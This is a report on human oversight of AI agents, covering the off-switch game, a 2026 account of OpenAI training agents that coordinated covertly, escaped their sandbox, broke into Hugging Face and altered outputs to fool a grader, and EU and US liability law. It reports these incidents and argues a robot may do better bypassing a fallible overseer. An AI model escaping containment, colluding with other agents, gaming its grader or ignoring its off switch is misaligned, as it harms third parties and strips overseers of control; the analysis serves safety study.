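A stop command is of little use if the agent has a reason to disable it. An agent with a fixed goal can have such a reason even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

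The robot is considering one action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

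$$\text{act immediately: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

$$\text{switch off: } 0$$

$$\text{defer to a perfect overseer: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so the robot does best by deferring. In general, let $U$ be the action's value to the human and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the human allows it. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

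$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In effect, the robot gains information about the action from the human's decision without losing anything.

Real overseers miss things. If the overseer catches a share $d$ of the bad cases and never blocks a good one, deferring is worth

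$$V = 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 \times (1-d) = 8d - 2$$

Deferring is worth 2 if the overseer catches half the bad cases and 0 if the overseer catches a quarter. Below a quarter, the robot would do better to switch itself off. The programmers who fixed 39% of silent errors would be just good enough, since deferring to them would be worth about 1.1, but the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands would fall short, at about −0.9. Deferring to an overseer who approves everything is worth −2, the same as if the robot had never asked.

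Blocking good actions can give the robot a reason to bypass the overseer. Suppose it now puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9, so that acting immediately is worth 7. If the overseer catches half the bad cases but also blocks 15% of the good ones, deferring is worth

$$0.85 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 6.65$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of an action's value will defer only to a human who never errs. If the human sometimes errs, the robot does slightly better by ignoring the off switch. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

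A robot can also be too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that such a robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people who reason imperfectly. It finds that the robot must then be uncertain to keep its off switch working, though uncertainty may not be enough.

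These results depend on strong assumptions. The robot must aim to benefit the human, its probability estimates must be sound, and it must do exactly what it proposed. The human must understand what the action would do, and asking the human must have no drawbacks. The game also covers only one decision, while an agent may make hundreds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but in their game people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. If the users are right, human oversight is least reliable when the most is at stake, contrary to the game's assumption.

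### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, not to benefit an uncertain human. They broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how this behaviour developed. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't access, so it tried to get out through the package store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

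OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks. In the security test, ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Training had sometimes rewarded similar workarounds, which made the agents more likely to repeat them. METR, which reviewed the July events with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

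The table lists the main incidents. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the September incident at OpenAI.

| Developer | When the system acted | What it did | When the developer noticed | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12–26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | Around 26 May, when an internal team saw some of the activity | No outside notification recorded |
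| OpenAI | 26 June–4 July | Agents took control of the package store | 27 June, and again on 5 July | JFrog, the store's developer, on 6 July |
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI | 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | Company executives and outside advisers |
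| Anthropic | From April | Three models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | By 30 July | The public, on 30 July |
| OpenAI | September | A research model gained limited internet access | By 20 September | The public, by 25 September |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

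Image reading played only a small part. In one series of actions, an agent had an outside service turn information into a picture of a web page, then extracted the information from the picture. The rest of OpenAI's account is almost entirely about commands, files and text messages, so a monitor that could read commands would have had plenty of evidence.

### What the overseers missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before 11 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

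After the package store failed on 4 July, staff found that an intruder had administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But the managers responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or how much that mattered. The security tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

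People had therefore noticed parts of the problem but had not put them together or acted on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The agents' shared credentials would have made it harder to tell which of them had done what. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It explored, somewhat cautiously, what it could do, so an overseer looking for obvious sabotage might well have dismissed its behaviour.

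Some models tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader by altering their outputs or message logs. OpenAI found that these changes did not affect the logs its monitors used, and it saw little evidence that models tried to deceive human reviewers. Staff could therefore have relied on those logs, which makes the missed warnings harder to excuse.

OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave about seven, and a single agent that posts a working password can let in many others. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day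 before the breach. The company made both assessments itself, after it knew what to look for.

### How long it took to stop

The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems. Monitoring had worked, but much of the damage happened after the alert.

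Stopping the test did not stop every copy of the models. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut it down. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disable 311 message-board folders and rebuild the compromised systems.

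Leftover material can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A stop procedure therefore has to include a search for anything the agents have created, copied or shared.

OpenAI staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. They no longer need proof of danger before they stop an agent. The company is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

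A simple cost comparison supports the change. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary pause. Stopping is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H+C}$$

If a pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $5 million, staff should stop the agent when the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%. The threshold is higher if stopping is dangerous, as it can be with a robot or a half-completed payment.

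### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have also paused some of their own development. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

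OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. This pause also covered evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

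OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying that no route exists. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

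OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Holding back a release protects customers, but the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional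 employees to safety-related work and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue during the pause.

Six weeks is a significant delay at the recent pace of progress. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. That estimate assumes a full stop, so the real loss should be smaller.

### The argument over a wider slowdown

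Amodei had called in September for companies to slow frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. His second essay, published with the November announcement, sets out five principles for US legislation:

- Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones.
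- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
- The law would pace frontier development more generally.

The speed limit would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. Anthropic already keeps new models that advance the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the June alert and the breach, which suggests that extra time is useful only if people use it to investigate and have the authority to stop the work.

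OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that the company wants an adjustable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. Such a cap would need a reliable measure of ability, and the best models are already hard to measure with existing tests.

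Some critics suspect the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the September call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies would write the rules and then shut out competitors. He also calls the regulator a single point of failure, since Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop an AI system. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing 11 days before the second essay, so it can afford compliance costs that a new company could not. But its own delay also puts it at a disadvantage, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

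Amodei says he wants a law because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Another common objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If US companies held back releases for six months, Chinese developers would also go about six months without new American models to learn from. By this estimate, release delays would probably preserve the American lead. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

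The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers gain by following, which is difficult to measure. It also favours delaying releases, which is the weaker kind of slowdown. The United States loses little of its lead that way because its companies keep building more capable models internally, but models can do harm before release, as when agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

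## Who answers for harm, and what the law asks of overseers

The rules that Amodei and OpenAI propose are meant to prevent harm. If an agent still causes harm, different people may have to explain it, take the blame and pay for it. For example, an employer can owe a customer money for a mistake that none of its staff could have foreseen. Philosophers have mostly argued about who is to blame, while courts have mostly decided who pays.

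### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Both rules depend on control. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, and accepts responsibility by using the machine.

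Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's performance would eventually become optimal, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

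Matthias concludes that nobody in such cases had enough control to deserve the blame. He argues that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

He doesn't think human supervision closes the gap, because some machines have better information than their supervisors and others act too quickly. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Office agents pose a milder version of this problem, since checking every step can take almost as long as doing the work.

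Today's agents only partly fit the argument. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so what changes during use is the agent's memory and the material it reads. A developer can therefore test the same model thousands of times, which is impossible with a lift that keeps adjusting its own settings, but still can't predict what an agent will do with a particular inbox. Matthias rejected good statistics as an answer, because a low error rate across all lifts doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails.

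### Replies to Matthias

A common reply is that people are responsible for deciding to use a machine, even if they can't predict what it will do. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter, while his critics think it is the main issue. An employer who gives an agent the company's bank password and no spending limit can't foresee which payment will go wrong, but can be blamed for taking the risk.

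In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that someone has to decide how often an autonomous weapon may fail, and that this person is responsible for setting a justified limit. Engineers are responsible for meeting it. If a weapon within a justified limit still kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a well-built bridge collapses in a freak storm. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), points out that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. People also demand explanations and expect others to change their behaviour, and they can do both even when the person held responsible had incomplete control.

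These replies work well when someone made a careless choice, but less well when several people each made a reasonable one. One company trains a model, another builds the harness, an employer connects the agent to its accounts, and an employee clicks "approve". Each can blame the others. This is largely a problem of proof, and good records would reduce it.

Some harm will still be nobody's fault. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Legislators can also make one party pay without proof of fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a victim can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

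### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), ask what people would need in order to remain responsible for a system that acts by itself. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
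- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The expense-claim agent from the start of this report could fail either condition. If the company wants to pay only for work travel but the agent claims private hotel nights because the form accepts them, the agent does not track the company's reasons. If the employee who approves the claim doesn't know that the agent guesses when information is missing, the error can't be traced to that employee in the required sense. It might still be traceable to a manager who knew about the guessing and deployed the agent anyway.

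Neither condition requires a person to watch the agent, so both are compatible with full autonomy in the sense used here. An unattended agent could meet both if it reliably stopped at doubtful cases and a manager understood its limits, while an overseer who approves every request may not help meet either one. But the conditions are hard to apply because they don't specify how reliably a system must track people's reasons, or whose reasons count when an employee wants a generous claim and the employer a strict one.

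### Overseers as crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be held responsible for automated systems they don't control. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, automated systems gave the operators confusing information, and much of the later attention went to the operators' mistakes.

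The prosecution of the safety driver in Tempe, but not of Uber, fits this pattern. A more recent case shows that courts can divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her companion. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Despite the driver's inattention, the jury held Tesla partly responsible for how it had designed and marketed a system that depended on attention. Another jury might divide the blame differently.

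### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight, which apply to "high-risk" systems. This category covers systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain products. The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

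According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table's examples are for an agent that shortlists job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent misreads some CV layouts, and notice if it suddenly rejects far more people |
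| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Read some applications before seeing the agent's ranking |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what a score of 72 does and does not mean |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends rejections to half the applicants |

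The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A company would therefore breach the Act if it sold a high-risk agent that nobody could stop, and so would an employer who assigned an untrained person to oversee it.

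For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. An overseer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers should be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can at each decision. The strength of Article 14 will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that oversight is effective or accept a stop button and brief written instructions as sufficient.

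### The 2026 postponement

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

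Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Many agents are updated frequently, so how regulators interpret "significant" could matter a lot. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The new regulation also removes machinery, including robots, from the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Overseers of factory robots should therefore get similar protections under that law.

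Another amendment weakens a duty that already applies. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An employer that offers a short course may find it easier to comply, even if the people who approve an agent's actions learn little from it.

### General-purpose agents under the Act

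An agent that can operate any program could shortlist job applicants, which is a high-risk use, as well as book flights. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification of such a system on how its provider presents it. If the provider's documents and advertising present the system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

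The draft also gives the provider's duties to a customer that changes an ordinary agent's intended purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk. The Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs or manage performance. The organisation would then have to assess the agent, document it and register it in an EU database, even though it never trained a model. A personnel department could take on these duties without realising it.

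Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the rules, because under the guidelines, linked systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose are assessed as a whole. Adding a human approver would not avoid the rules either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk.

Filing an expense claim is not on the list of sensitive uses. Article 14 probably would not apply to an agent sold only for that purpose, although it might apply to one that used the claims to evaluate employees' behaviour. The broad reading could still cover a general-purpose agent that someone uses for expenses. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

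### Defective software as a product

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

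Several provisions suit agents well. A court judging whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduced through an update. The developer of a faulty model can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company that built the finished product. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It can make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Such rules could include requirements of the AI Act.

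The directive protects natural persons, not companies, and covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

The directive may help if a home robot scalds a child or an agent deletes a family's photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if an agent sends $2,000 of an employer's money to the wrong account, the employer would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

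### American laws on actions and on developers

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 that applies across the economy, but older laws cover much of what agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. A company whose agent orders 500 chairs can't escape the contract just because nobody read the order.

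California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies a similar principle to claims for damages. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In effect, the law rules out Matthias's gap as a defence but leaves courts to decide who should pay.

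Other recent rules concern how developers manage extreme risks. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on the same day, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The possible causes it lists include theft by false pretences that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight. Some false expense claims fit that description, but a claim for a few hotel nights is several hundred thousand times too small to meet the damage threshold.

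New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers and will require them to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's audit law also targets developers' safety practices. None of these laws gives an employer a procedure for recovering money lost through an agent's ordinary mistake.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 does even less for victims, because it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

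Europe has comparable rules for developers in its code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI had clearly assigned such roles before July, someone might have had both the information and the authority to stop the test after the June alert. However, a developer that manages these responsibilities well can still supply a model that makes mistakes, such as misreading a hotel bill.

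### Court decisions on automated systems

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

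The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to agents. A company that lets software speak to customers on its behalf is responsible for what the software tells them, whether or not any employee saw the message. The chatbot only gave information, so the case leaves open what happens when an agent exceeds its permissions, for example by promising a refund the company had told it never to offer.

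In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a supplier of recruitment software for discrimination. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the selection to its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the system discriminated, but they suggest that a supplier can't always leave responsibility with its customers when its software makes part of their decisions.

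A third dispute is about computer-use agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then temporarily paused the order. If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, an agent will need permission from the website's owner as well as the user, and its provider will have to check whether each site allows it.

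### Who owes what for a false expense claim

Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example submits the full hotel bill of $2,353.99 for four nights, though only one night was for work. The employee clicks "approve", the employer pays, and an auditor finds the error a year later. If each night cost the same, about $1,765 of the claim is false.

The employee has to return the money, since an overpayment isn't theirs to keep just because software requested it. Whether the employee also did something wrong depends on what they knew. Knowingly approving the private nights would be dishonest, and using an agent wouldn't change that. If the approval screen showed "Hotel, 4 nights, business", the employee was at least careless. If it showed only the total and a green tick, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen.

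The employer loses its own money at first, and can ask for it back. It also chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how much time employees had to check its work. Disciplining the employee would be hard to justify if the company had told staff to trust the agent and approve quickly. The employer's position is more serious if it passes the cost on. If it bills a client for the trip, it has made a false statement and has to correct it, much as Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot said. If it charges the trip to a US federal grant, it could be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies.

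The agent provider owes what it promised in its contract and advertising. If it advertised that the agent always asks about doubtful expenses, and the agent guessed instead, the employer has a reasonable complaint. But software contracts often cap compensation, sometimes at the fees the customer paid. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the employer, because the employer is a company and its loss is purely financial.

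The model developer usually has no contract with the employer unless it also sells the agent. Its main duties are to the agent provider, and in the EU these include supplying information about the model's abilities and limits. If a model update caused the agent to stop asking questions, the agent provider might have a claim against the developer. Such a claim would be difficult for the employer, who would first have to show that the model was at fault and not the harness, the instructions or the receipt.

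### What the records would have to show

The same false claim could have several causes, and different people would answer for them.

| Cause of the error | Record that would reveal it | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee said all four nights were for work | The original request and any later answers | Employee |
| The agent guessed, then asked for approval | The run log and the approval screen exactly as shown | Employee if the screen was clear; provider or employer if it was not |
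| The agent misread the receipt | The receipt image and the figures the agent extracted | Employer at first; provider if it broke a promise about accuracy |
| The employer's travel policy was out of date | The version the agent read | Employer |
| A receipt contained hidden instructions | The original file and the agent's actions after opening it | The attacker, if found; otherwise employer or provider, depending on their safeguards |
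| A software update changed the agent's behaviour | Version numbers, and tests from before and after the update | Provider, or the developer under its contract with the provider |

To settle most of these cases, investigators need a computer-use agent's screenshots as well as a list of its clicks. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason for a guess. The records should come from outside the agent's control, so that it can't alter them, and should identify the agent separately from the employee.

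Logs may also be deleted before anyone needs them. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. In this example the auditor arrives after a year, and the agent probably isn't high-risk anyway. An employer should therefore keep an agent's records for as long as it keeps the expense claims. The drawback is that the screenshots may contain bank details and private emails that the company would otherwise have no reason to store.

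Records can also be used against people who didn't expect it. If the log shows that an employee approved a claim after two seconds, the employer may call that negligence. But if it shows that everyone in the department approves claims that quickly, and that managers could see this, the employee can argue that the company knew its checks were useless.

### Whether a required overseer adds safety

Critics argue that oversight requirements mainly provide someone to blame. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues think the burden of overseeing AI agents currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it. The experiments in which overseers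 missed about half of an agent's errors support both arguments.

The objection is convincing against a rule that requires only that a person approve the result. Such a rule gives a company an employee to blame and no reason to make that employee's job possible. The objection is less convincing against Article 14, which makes providers responsible for designing systems that people can understand and stop. Deployers must also choose competent overseers. Some of these measures help even when the overseer is inattentive. For example, a colleague who notices the problem first can use a working stop function.

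A test from American negligence law shows why effectiveness should matter. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a share $p$ of claims are false, each costs $L$, an overseer catches a share $d$ of them and each review costs $R$, review is worthwhile when

$$R < d\,p\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{R}{p\,L}$$

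If 2% of claims are false by $1,765 each and a five-minute review costs $5, the overseer has to catch at least 14% of the false claims for the review to be worth its cost. Overseers as good as the programmers who fixed 39% of silent errors would easily meet that threshold. Overseers like the hired testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands would fall just short, so their reviews would cost the employer more than they saved. Courts use Hand's test as a guide and don't expect exact figures, but an employer that has never measured $d$ can't know whether its reviews are worth their cost.

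Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency must show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Regulators could do the same for agents by asking deployers to report how often overseers catch planted errors and how much time each overseer had. An employer could then hold an overseer responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but the employer would be responsible for errors that its tests had shown overseers usually miss.
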